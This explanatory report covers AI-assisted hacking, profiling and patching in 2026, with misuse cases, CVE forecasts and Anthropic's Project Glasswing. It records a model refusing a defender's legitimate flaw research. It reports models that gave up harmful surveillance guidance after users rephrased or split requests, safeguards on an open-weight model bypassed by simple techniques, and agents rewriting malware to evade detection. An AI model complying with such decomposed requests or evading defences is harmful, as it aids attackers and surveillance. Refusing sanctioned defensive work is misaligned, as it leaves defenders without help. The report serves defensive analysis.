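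Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, also used Claude. One breached a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another step of that operation, the attackers collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The affiliates would have stolen data without AI, but the agents made them faster and let them work in computer systems they didn't fully understand.

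The table compares how many organizations each espionage or activist group targeted with how many it is known to have got into.

| Attackers | Organizations targeted | Known access |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | About 30 | A handful |
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 | Email records from at least eight |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 | At least three |
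| French-speaking activist | 42 | At least 14 |

Retellings easily blur the difference between the columns. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says that the Russian campaign "hit" more than 20 organizations, but Anthropic's figure includes organizations that the group had only probed or that appeared only in its plans.

The Chinese-speaking group kept agents searching for flaws in security products and network equipment around the clock. One of these searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group used its own laboratory to confirm several flaws, but some of the possible zero-days may not be real, since models also report flaws that don't exist. The case of the two students shows how much less experience is now needed, though one had been an intern at a security company and was applying for jobs in offensive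 hacking.

The Russian group used its AI agents differently, to evade security products. These products recognize known malicious programs, so an attacker whose program has been recognized has to spend time rewriting it. The group's agents checked whether its programs were being recognized and automatically rewrote those that were until the products no longer recognized them. This defence worked partly by making attackers do tedious work, and Carlini and colleagues expected defences of that kind to weaken.

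Most of the attackers got in by familiar means such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched equipment. Anthropic says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. This fits the view of Rapid7's Christiaan Beek and the Talos analysts that attackers already had more weaknesses than they could use. AI helped these attackers exploit more of those existing weaknesses. The activist was a partial exception and used a previously undocumented WordPress flaw against at least four sites.

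### Websites that shut themselves down

In August 2026, researchers at Wiz used AI to find a flaw in PHP, which became public in October along with a second flaw. Every PHP version of the past decade had at least one of the two. On 21 October, the day the patches were released, governments and companies took websites offline until they could install the patches. Greig (2026) puts the number of websites in the hundreds in the headline of *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*, while Scribner (2026) writes of dozens in *Black October*.

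Estimates of how many sites were exposed also differ in which websites they count. Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026) says nearly 70% of websites needed the update. Scribner gives roughly the same percentage, but only of websites whose programming language is known.

Reports differ on whether attackers succeeded in exploiting the flaws on that first day. Krebs on Security reported that attackers were already exploiting them, and the internet company Cloudflare said it had detected some exploitation. The security company watchTowr saw people trying to use the flaws with tools written with AI's help, but said that nobody had succeeded yet and that this would probably change soon. These accounts may be compatible, because security companies often count an attempt as exploitation. A day later, Scribner reported that many organizations had avoided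 serious harm, but it was too early to be sure, because an intruder can install a hidden way back into a server and leave it unused for months.

The clearest damage in those two days was therefore the downtime, which website owners chose as the safer option. Without AI, there would probably have been no shutdown that week. The flaws had existed for decades, and Wiz wrote that proving they were exploitable was "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve". But the flaws would still have been there for somebody else to find. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security company Calif had independently found one of them using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two teams had therefore found the same flaw with AI, and such rediscovery weakens coordinated disclosure.

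OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, AI had found the flaws before attackers did, but it could not have known whether an intelligence service had quietly used one of them. OpenAI and Wiz also both sell products that benefit from the story, although the patches confirm that the flaws were real.

The patches didn't cover PHP 8.1 or older versions, which the PHP project no longer updates, so a small business on one of those versions had to upgrade, find a fix elsewhere or remain exposed. If the dental practices' booking program ran on PHP 8.1, its makers would have had to upgrade it or find a fix before any of the practices were safe.

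Calif also used AI to find a serious flaw in Java, a programming language that most of the largest American companies use. Oracle, which maintains a widely used version, released a patch in November, and *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026) reported the discovery on 17 November. CISA warned the same evening that an attacker without a password might be able to take over a server (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug*). Other products often contain a copy of Java, so a company may have to search its software to find out whether it is affected. The discovery shows that AI can help find a serious flaw in heavily examined software, but it isn't evidence of an attack.

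### Files on people

The French-speaking activist also built a search engine for exposing people connected with a political movement. Visitors to hidden websites could look them up by name. The search engine combined tens of millions of records from older data breaches with material from the activist's own break-ins. The stolen material included party donor and member lists, and one database of about 140,000 records contained people's political opinions.

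The activist aggregated the records and put the result online, so the exposure in this case is documented. Many of the records had already leaked, but anyone looking up one party member would have had to find the right files, make their formats match and search each one. With AI, one person did that work for everyone who visited the site. A programmer without AI could have built something similar, but probably could not have attacked 42 organizations at the same time.

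Governments appear more often than criminals in Anthropic's cases about profiling. A Chinese operation compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Taiwanese Christians and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The targets included both public figures and private citizens, and each file had a place for scandals and other possible leverage. Anthropic says a single office was producing thousands of investigations a month, work that had once required many teams. It gives no earlier staff or output figures, so the reduction in labor can't be calculated.

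In a related case, Claude refused to help with a report on suppressing unrest, but the user rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens to be put under "control". Another office collected the route of a planned pro-democracy march in Vancouver. It is unknown whether the police later questioned any of the ten or whether anyone watched the marchers.

One Iranian group used an AI agent for open-source intelligence, profiling hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, starting from an existing list of targets. Another compiled open-source information about American warships, including the names of personnel taken from the captions of public military photographs. These people had been protected mainly by the effort needed to collect material that was already public.

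There is less evidence on deanonymization. An Iranian unit used Claude to build tools that linked messaging accounts and phone numbers to real identities, and other operators then used such tools to monitor Iranians. Anthropic doesn't say that these tools inferred identities from people's writing, as Lermen and colleagues' agents did. The tools may only have looked up account details in a database.

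An AI system can also expose someone without an organized attack. In early 2026 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, gave out the legal name of a performer who used a stage name. In such cases, a chatbot may just be repeating a name from a web page, which saves users the work of finding the page but involves no inference. Misidentification is a separate danger. US immigration enforcement uses contractors and software to locate people, and has misidentified some of them. Such mistakes can lead to the wrong person being detained.

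### Who reports, and what stays hidden

A case becomes public only if somebody notices it, recognizes AI's part in it and has a reason to publish. Suppose AI helps with 200 break-ins at large companies and 1,000 at small offices in one year. If half of the first group and 1% of the second become public, readers will learn of 100 break-ins at large companies and ten at small offices. They will conclude that break-ins are ten times as common at large companies, when they are actually five times as common at small offices. Rapid7's 8% figure for AI-assisted attacks depends on the same kind of selection.

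Victims often keep attacks quiet because publicity can bring lawsuits and drive away customers. Security companies have reasons to publicize threats that their products address. An AI company can see misuse only of its own model, and only where its monitoring works. The most careful attackers may use a model that runs on their own machines. For example, a consultant for Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards, but the finished system ran on local models, so closing the consultant's account did not stop it.

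Anthropic says that it published the most notable cases it found, and that these "aren't typical misuse". The number of published cases therefore doesn't show how many there were in total, and an increase from one report to the next could come from hiring more investigators. Outsiders can check parts of some cases, although The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that the company makes claims nobody can verify. The September report lists internet addresses and names of malicious programs that other companies can check, and Microsoft had published an account of one of the Russian group's methods in July. A 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described much the same capabilities in a product from a surveillance company that appears in the report.

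Some of Anthropic's admissions are awkward for the company, which makes them more believable. Its model refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but refused less consistently when the user split the work into smaller pieces. Claims about how much AI helped are harder to trust, because they make the company's product look powerful and there is no similar group of attackers without AI for comparison.

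### Documented harm in the four fields

In the table, "common" means that there are many separate documented incidents. It says nothing about an average person's or company's risk.

| Field | Documented use of AI | Documented harm |
|---|---|---|
| Software and network attacks | By criminals, activists and states | Common: stolen data, extortion |
| Records aggregation | By states, criminals and an activist | Rare: a public search engine for exposing people |
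| Open-source intelligence | Mostly by states | No injury traced to a particular profile |
| Deanonymization | A few cases | Rare, and mostly not from reading somebody's posts |

Even the incidents in the first row are weak evidence that AI-discovered flaws are already causing widespread harm. Most began with a stolen password or an old weakness, and in the PHP case the best-documented harm came from precautions.

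The other three rows probably understate the harm more than the first does. A company may learn of a break-in from a ransom demand, but nobody notifies a person when a stranger compiles a file on them. If the home-brewing poster's former husband used an AI agent to find her address, she would know that he had come to her door, but not how he had found it. The police would record stalking, and unless they examined his computer, they would not count the case as one involving AI.

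## Forecasts of which protections fail first

By December 2026, several forecasts about AI and security were old enough to check. Forecasters who expected AI to find many more software flaws were right, though most underestimated how many. Those who expected a matching rise in successful attacks have so far been only partly right. Very few forecasts concern privacy.

### Ptacek's predictions

Thomas Ptacek wrote *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* after Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had found 500 serious flaws. He expected that within months, agents would suddenly transform the search for flaws.

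He thought agents would do a substantial amount of high-impact vulnerability research, perhaps most of it, and that has probably happened. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Josh Bressers of VulnCheck telling The Register that AI-assisted searching drives "a majority of what we're seeing". Bressers meant all flaws, including minor ones, but AI also helped find the PHP and Java flaws that caused the most alarm in the autumn.

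Ptacek also predicted that open-source maintainers, who had complained for 18 months about worthless AI-written reports, would soon struggle to keep up with genuine ones. The maintainers of curl and rclone have since described a similar problem.

His prediction that attackers would stop choosing targets carefully and "just aim at everything" is harder to score. The attacks on OpenEMR decoys a day after disclosure fit it, but most attackers in the documented cases relied on stolen passwords and old weaknesses. Cornelißen reports that, by VulnCheck's count, the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. Because the total number of flaws doubled, the number exploited rose from about 670 in 2025 to roughly 1,400 this year. CISA's catalogue grew much more slowly. Neither count shows whether attackers have moved on to neglected products or are using more flaws in the usual ones.

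Ptacek was least worried about the Chrome browser and phones, because their makers employ experts and send updates automatically. He worried more about equipment that someone has to repair on site. The same reasoning applies to old home routers and baby monitors, whose main protection was that nobody bothered to attack them. A baby monitor is worth little to a criminal, but it can give access to other devices on the home network. Families have no security staff, so such attacks could become common long before they appear in any statistics.

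Ptacek expected layered defences to fail against "full-chain exploits", which get through every layer from first contact to control of the machine. A friend at a large software company argued instead that the layers would keep exploits difficult even after agents made flaws easy to find. The tests from April mostly support the friend. Mythos Preview could not break into the Linux kernel over a network, and its Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox. In December, two OpenAI models got through AISI's better-defended simulated network, which supports Ptacek's forecast, although moving between machines inside a company is a different problem from escaping a browser's sandbox.

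Ptacek also wrote that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would match the capabilities he described in nine months. That period ended in November at the earliest. In August, DeepSeek V4 Pro found several flaws related to the cohttp problem after Anil Madhavapeddy told it what kind to look for. Opus 4.6 had found its 500 flaws with little or no prompting, so the DeepSeek result only comes close to confirming the forecast. Running an open-weight model on the libraries Opus 4.6 searched would be a fair test.

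Finally, he called keeping source code secret the weakest defence of all, since agents can work directly from the finished program. Microsoft's record numbers of fixes are weak evidence for this claim, because Microsoft's own engineers can read the source code, while an outsider would have to work without it.

### Official warnings

In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI would "almost certainly" increase the number and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. UK intelligence analysts use that phrase for a probability of about 95% or more. An increase was likely with or without AI, because internet crime losses reported to the FBI had already been growing by around 40% a year, mostly due to scams and cryptocurrency fraud.

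NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, said that AI would probably spread hacking ability to more people and would mainly improve existing techniques. Anthropic's cases from 2026 support both predictions, since they include an activist and two undergraduates, and none relied on an entirely new technique.

The NCSC also said that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attacks had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. Rapid7's average for the third quarter of 2026 was three days, still within the range the NCSC had described, though individual cases were faster. Without an earlier Rapid7 figure, we can't tell how much of this speed is new.

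The NCSC's riskiest judgment was that fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely" before 2027, meaning a probability of roughly 25% to 35%. Its reason was that skilled people would have to stay involved. That reason looks weaker now that models can complete such an attack on a test network. The judgment itself has held so far, because people still chose the targets in the documented real attacks.

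In May 2026, the NCSC told organizations to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave". Hendrix and Faler list the phrase among at least 25 names people have coined for the surge. Microsoft's monthly fixes began to surge in June, the month after the warning.

A month later, an international alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI models able to overwhelm government and business defences were months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). The agencies were forecasting what models could do, which is easier to predict than what attackers will do with them.

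### How many flaws people expected

In February 2026, the non-profit Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) forecast a median of 59,427 CVEs for the year, with a 90% chance that the total would fall between 30,012 and 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). The upper limit is almost four times the lower one, so the range is too wide to help a company decide how many people to hire.

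In June, FIRST raised its forecast for 2026 to about 66,000 CVEs (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*). The actual total passed that number in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September* (2026). The total passed 100,000 in mid-November and was growing by roughly 600 a day, so it will probably finish the year above the top of February's forecast range.

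The June revision failed because its data ended in April, when the surge in CVEs had barely begun. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, calculated that 6,420 more CVEs had appeared by then than FIRST had forecast, an excess of 46.3%, which implies a total of about 20,300 in four months. He compared that count with a February forecast that he gives as 43,757 for the year. The widely reported median was 59,427, and a third of that is about 19,800, so by that measure the count was almost exactly on schedule.

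FIRST also forecast workloads in its June *Vulnerability Forecast Update*. It told software maintainers to prepare for twice as much work, but expected the work of patching live systems to stay steady through the end of 2026 because software companies would put more fixes into each update without releasing updates more often. One Microsoft update can indeed contain 1,400 fixes. But the PHP and Java flaws each forced urgent patching, and Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos Preview had found. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and others. Hendrix and Faler say the timing suggests that hurried patches were breaking systems. FIRST was right about maintainers but underestimated the work of patching live systems, at least at large organizations.

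### Whether the surge will level off

In their October article, Talos analysts Dontje and Yves Younan predict that the number of newly discovered flaws will level off and then fall. They argue that most of the new discoveries come from old code in well-known products, and that programmers will eventually fix this backlog. They also expect developers to have AI check new code before releasing it. In the past, they note, when researchers discovered a new type of flaw, reports of it surged for a while and then declined.

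To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose existing software contains 200,000 flaws that today's agents could find, agents find 5% of those remaining each month, and programmers add 2,000 new ones a month. Discoveries begin at 10,000 a month, drop to about 6,300 after a year and 4,300 after two, and eventually settle at 2,000.

The assumption of a fixed backlog is the weak point. If a better model could find another 200,000 old flaws, it would initially add 10,000 discoveries a month. Agents may also move on to programs that nobody has examined before. FIRST's June update attributes rising CVE numbers partly to open-source projects receiving attention for the first time and to the general growth of software.

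In November, Linus Torvalds said that Linux might be past the worst. This is early support for Talos's forecast, though a single release is weak evidence of a trend. Slashdot reported that the test version he was announcing was large partly because he had left code out of the previous one. Microsoft's count was still rising in October.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, is much more worried. He wrote on X that a "vulnerability tsunami" was coming "in just a few months" and that there would not be enough time to patch critical infrastructure. ABC News' *A 'code red' for cybersecurity?* (2026) dated the post to August. The Express dated it to November, but ABC had already quoted it on 30 October. After the PHP flaws became public in October, Clinton added that things would get "a lot worse before they get better" and that defenders needed to hold on for about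 18 months, until roughly April 2028.

He reasons that AI finds flaws faster than operators of water and electricity systems can install patches. He advised organizations to block outside access to their most sensitive networks, which protects even unpatched machines (Kitson, 2026, *Anthropic warns of growing cyber threat as AI discovers software vulnerabilities*). He wanted security chiefs to ask their boards to fund such basic measures rather than AI.

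Both forecasts could come true, because Talos is forecasting how many flaws people will discover, while Clinton is worried about flaws that remain in equipment after a patch exists. If discoveries fell by half next year, a pumping station last updated in 2019 would be no harder to attack, and it might be easier because researchers would have published more of its flaws.

Clinton's employer, Anthropic, sells the models that find the flaws and has begun offering help to infrastructure operators, so his warnings also advertise its work. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that its programme with partners had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, even though finding flaws was easier than ever. The cases reported so far include data thefts, extortion and websites that closed as a precaution, but none in which a flaw found by AI was used to bring down a power or water system.

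### The usual direction of error

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and found that most people had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated it the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

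Forecasters also underestimated AI's security skills. In a survey cited in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, respondents gave a median forecast of 62% for the best AI score on Cybench, a set of hacking-competition puzzles, by the end of 2025. The actual score was 82%. Their forecasts for mathematics and AI research tasks were much closer.

It is less clear whether people also underestimate harm. Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output or employment by now. A capable model changes the economy only after companies reorganize their work around it. Criminals face delays too, since they must still move stolen money and avoid arrest. These delays may explain why exploitation grew more slowly than the alarmed forecasters feared, even though far more flaws were discovered than FIRST forecast.

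But criminals don't need anyone's approval to try a new tool, and they can switch to one in an afternoon, so harm could catch up with AI's capabilities faster than economic output does. If Clinton's timing is off by as much as company leaders' usually was, his "a few months" from August could extend to the spring of 2027, and a quiet winter before then would be weak evidence that he was wrong.

### Forecasts that are still open

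The table lists forecasts that nobody can fully score yet.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wes | July 2026 | 30% chance of two documented attacks on US federal systems through flaws left unfixed after CISA's deadline | End of 2026 |
| FIRST | February 2026 | Median of 51,018 CVEs in 2027 | End of 2027 |
| State of AI Report | 2026 | An AI-led attack steals a closed model's complete weights | 2027 |
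| Mandia, Adamski and Stamos | March 2026 | Two years that favour attackers | March 2028 |
| Clinton | October 2026 | About 18 months before conditions improve | April 2028 |

*The Patch Deadline Is Becoming an Attacker's Watchlist* (Wes, 2026), from the security company AlphaHunt, makes the most precisely worded forecast. Attacks count only if public reports document them by 31 December, so the forecast could fail even if the attacks happened but were kept secret. Wes also notes that a real case would not prove that the attackers chose their victim because a deadline had passed.

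FIRST's forecast for 2027, reported in ITPro's *CVEs are set to top 50,000 this year, marking a record high* (2026), predates the surge. For it to come true, the total would have to fall by about half, and even Talos does not predict that for next year.

The prediction in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) concerns a closed model's weights, the numbers that make it work, which its developer keeps secret. They are a valuable, well-guarded target, so their theft would reveal little about protections that depend on attackers ignoring a target. In the fourth forecast, three security leaders interviewed by Otto (2026) for *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* said that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them and that most organizations were unprepared. They didn't say what would prove them wrong. Neither did the more than 100 signatories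 of an open letter about a "limited window" for defence, described in CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026).

### Privacy and early warning

None of these forecasts covers how many people AI agents will identify or profile. The NCSC mentions deanonymization once, as a danger when companies collect a lot of data from users of their AI systems, and gives no probability. Lermen and colleagues expect their attack to become cheaper as models improve, but give no price or date.

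One reason for the neglect is that forecasters need something to count. FIRST can predict the number of CVEs because a public catalogue records them, but no catalogue lists people whom a stranger has identified. Forecasters could still ask narrower questions, such as whether a court will, by the end of 2027, describe a stalker who used an AI agent to identify a victim from pseudonymous posts. Such a case would be important, but its absence would mean little because police seldom look for this kind of evidence.

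Repeated experiments would give earlier warning than court cases. The figures below, from studies and counts in earlier sections, could serve as starting points.

| Measure | Starting point | Sign that a protection is weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per correct name for a pseudonymous account | $1.50 to $6 | Lower cost at the same precision |
| Cost per correct answer about a named person | $2.30 to $7 | Lower cost for the harder questions |
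| Known flaws newly attacked each month | About seven | A sustained rise |
| Delay from disclosure to first attack | Three days on average | More attacks within hours |
| Delay before attacks on decoys running little-used software | One day for OpenEMR | Similar delays for many small programs |

The first measure is the most useful for the home-brewing poster. Researchers could repeat the test on Hacker News users every six months, requiring 90% precision each time so that the costs stay comparable. They would need new accounts for each test, in case newer models had learned the answers from discussion of the earlier one.

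The average delay before attacks can be misleading on its own. Suppose attackers exploit ten new flaws after three days each, and then cheap agents let them exploit ten more that have been public for 200 days. The average delay rises from three days to more than 100, although attackers are now using twice as many flaws. The number of attacks and the spread of delays should therefore appear alongside the average.

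Severity should also be reported separately. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) tracks the number and severity of CVEs since 2020 and sorts them by the organization that reported them. An analyst can then see whether a jump comes from dangerous flaws across many products or from one company that has begun reporting its minor ones. Gamblin attributed nearly all of the excess up to April to two organizations.

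## Evidence on measures that protect software

Some software protections have been measured for years. Giving defenders a strong model before attackers get one, the most publicized response to AI-discovered flaws, is only eight months old.

### Giving defenders the model first

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected organizations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The eleven outside partners named at the launch included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). Many other organizations rely on these partners' software, so a single fix can protect millions of users before a criminal has a similar model.

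Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. One partner, Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organizations would get access.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By May, the model had rated 6,202 of its findings there as serious. Reviewers checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 (91%) were real flaws, but judged only 1,094 to be serious. The model had therefore overrated the severity of nearly a third of the confirmed flaws.

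Getting the flaws fixed was harder than finding them. The table combines the May update with figures from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

| Who had to fix the flaws | Reported | Known to be fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source maintainers, by 22 May (serious flaws only) | 530 | 75 |
| Open-source maintainers, by 30 November (all flaws) | 5,087 | 629 |
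| Companies scanning their own code with an Anthropic tool, first three weeks | Not published | Over 2,100 |
| Anthropic, in its own systems | Not published | Over 18,000 |

Maintainers had fixed about 14% of the reported flaws in the first count and 12% in the second. At their average pace since April, they would need more than four years to fix the rest. The true pace is probably somewhat faster, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without public notice. The companies fixed flaws faster mainly because they could change their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

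Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* said that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that there was "something fishy about the data". VulnCheck pointed out in November that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in two months but recorded only 15 more fixes.

Part of this criticism compares the wrong numbers. Anthropic's 37,966 findings are possible flaws, and outside reviewers had checked only 6,376 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the public list covers only open-source projects, so it omits any flaws that Microsoft or Cisco found in their own products and quietly patched.

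Glasswing led to thousands of repairs, but nobody knows how many attacks it prevented. Anthropic's list contains a growing number of duplicates, which shows that other people would have found some of the same flaws anyway.

The programme also left out most software makers. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes the initial access as limited to a few major technology companies. In October Anthropic began offering free scans to open-source projects that sign up. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had enough people to review only about 6,000. The new service therefore sends maintainers reports that no person has checked (Kovacs, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, 2026). It reaches more projects, but the maintainers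 have to check the reports themselves. The makers of the dental booking program would not benefit from either arrangement unless their code were open source, though they could still pay to scan it with a publicly available model.

### How long the head start lasts

A head start ends when attackers can get a similar model without the developer's permission. The most likely source is an open-weight model, because anyone can run one privately and remove its safeguards.

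AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months earlier through most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost an average of $0.28, compared with $12.50 for the closed model it roughly matched.

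AISI warned that open models might take longer to match Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large advance. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on security tests. But in September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models had already arrived. They cited GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that could build complete exploits by itself. Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

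Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and an outside test gave a more modest result. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but still behind the leading closed models. Both assessments can be right, because those closed models had improved since April.

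The head start over open models was therefore probably about five months for many tasks and longer for the hardest attacks. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, so they could fix any one of these flaws within five months, but nowhere near all of them.

Anthropic has since tried to make strong models widely available without giving attackers the same help. In November it released two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, but organizations have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. In October, Anthropic had merged Glasswing and its programme for verified security professionals into three levels of access, which the journalist Drew Todd describes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

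The evidence that these safeguards work comes mostly from Anthropic. In its simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never got past the Claude models'. A determined attacker might use more elaborate techniques, or split a task into harmless-looking pieces, as one Iranian user did. Safeguards also stop some defenders, as Anil Madhavapeddy found when Claude Fable refused to help him with the cohttp flaw.

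### Patching faster

In September 2026 Canonical, which develops Ubuntu Linux, announced that it would release kernel updates every two weeks. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) quotes the company's plan to offer temporary workarounds within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw's disclosure.

If fixes become ready at random times, they wait a week on average under a two-week cycle. That is longer than the three days attackers took on average in Rapid7's data, so the workarounds may matter more than the new cycle, although some flaws have no safe workaround. Canonical has not published evidence on whether the change has prevented break-ins.

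Anthropic is putting pressure on developers as well as users. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that from January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before it publishes the report, and 45 days for other flaws. The company says it is making the change because other people increasingly find the same flaws. It allows exceptions for flaws that take longer to fix, such as those in critical infrastructure.

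Wiz reported the PHP flaw in August. Under a strict 30-day limit, it would have published the flaw on 23 September, two days after the PHP team acknowledged the report and four weeks before anyone could install a patch. But Anthropic will also ask an outside coordinator to step in if maintainers don't respond within 15 days. In the PHP case, that would have happened in early September, and the repair might have started sooner.

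### When patches break things

Companies have good reasons to test a patch before installing it. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* explains that large organizations are slow to install updates because an update can break other systems that depend on the software. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world.

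The evidence that rushed patches caused the outages of November 2026 is weaker. According to Hendrix and Faler, the outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency, Apple and others. The link is plausible because so many organizations were patching at once. But large organizations have outages in ordinary months too, and only an account of what failed in each case could show whether patches were the cause.

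In a made-up example, a company is deciding whether to spend three days testing a patch before installing it on a public web server. Each day of delay carries a 0.1% chance of a break-in that would cost $5 million, for an expected loss of $5,000 a day. Installing the patch untested carries a 2% chance of an outage that would cost $500,000, and testing would lower that chance to 0.5%. Testing would reduce the expected cost of outages by $7,500 but add $15,000 in expected losses from break-ins, so the company should install the patch immediately. On an internal server with a tenth of the risk of a break-in, the delay would add only $1,500 in expected losses, and testing would be worthwhile.

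AI makes delaying a patch riskier because attacks take less effort. It also leads to more vulnerability discoveries, and so to more patches that could break something. If each patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage, a company that goes from 100 patches a year to 300 should expect six outages a year instead of two.

A company can avoid some of these outages by rushing only the patches for the most dangerous flaws, but severity ratings are an unreliable way to identify them. The WordPress flaw that let anonymous visitors take over a standard site scored only 7.5 out of 10, according to TrustedSec. One official notice rated it "high" and another "critical". TrustedSec recommends asking instead whether an attacker can reach the flaw, whether it affects a common configuration and what the attacker would gain. WordPress's developers considered this one serious enough to force automatic updates,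 which spared many small website owners the decision.

Speed also costs money. If each of Bank of America's 1,000 contractors costs $100 an hour, which is a guess, the bank is paying $4 million a week. A regional hospital could not afford that, although AI may eventually do more of the work. Schneier on Security suggests that AI could test patches on a simulated copy of a company's systems, but this is still a proposal, and the essay expresses less confidence in AI's ability to patch flaws than in its ability to find them.

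None of these measures helps with equipment that nobody can patch remotely, such as old industrial controllers, or with cheap devices whose makers have no security team. Owners can replace this equipment, disconnect it from the internet or put a filter in front of it that blocks known attacks. In October, Anthropic began a programme with 11 companies to help protect industrial systems, Kovacs reported, but no published results show whether it works.

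### Making whole types of flaw impossible

Programmers can easily make memory errors in older languages such as C and C++. *Memory-safe* languages such as Rust automatically prevent most of these errors, and an attacker's AI agent can't find the prevented ones no matter how long it searches.

Some of the best evidence comes from Android, where Google began writing most new code in memory-safe languages but left most of the old code alone. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, and from 223 a year to fewer than 50. In 2025 it reported that Android's Rust code had about a thousand times fewer memory vulnerabilities per line than its C and C++ code.

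The thousandfold difference may be exaggerated, because researchers have had less time to examine the Rust code and engineers chose which parts to write in Rust. But even a hundredfold difference would be far larger than most security measures achieve. The fall in the total is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that a company doesn't have to rewrite everything, because programmers gradually find and fix the errors in old code.

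The main objection to memory-safe languages is that they don't prevent logic flaws, such as the one in the dental booking program. The WordPress flaw began with confusion about which request the program had already checked, so it wasn't a memory error either.

### Limiting what an intruder can reach

*Isolation* is meant to limit the damage from flaws that remain in software. A browser's sandbox is one example. A company can also divide its network so that someone who breaks into a receptionist's laptop can't reach the payroll server.

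TrustedSec argues that trying harder doesn't get an attacker past a real barrier. Mythos Preview's failure to break into Linux over a network partly supports this.

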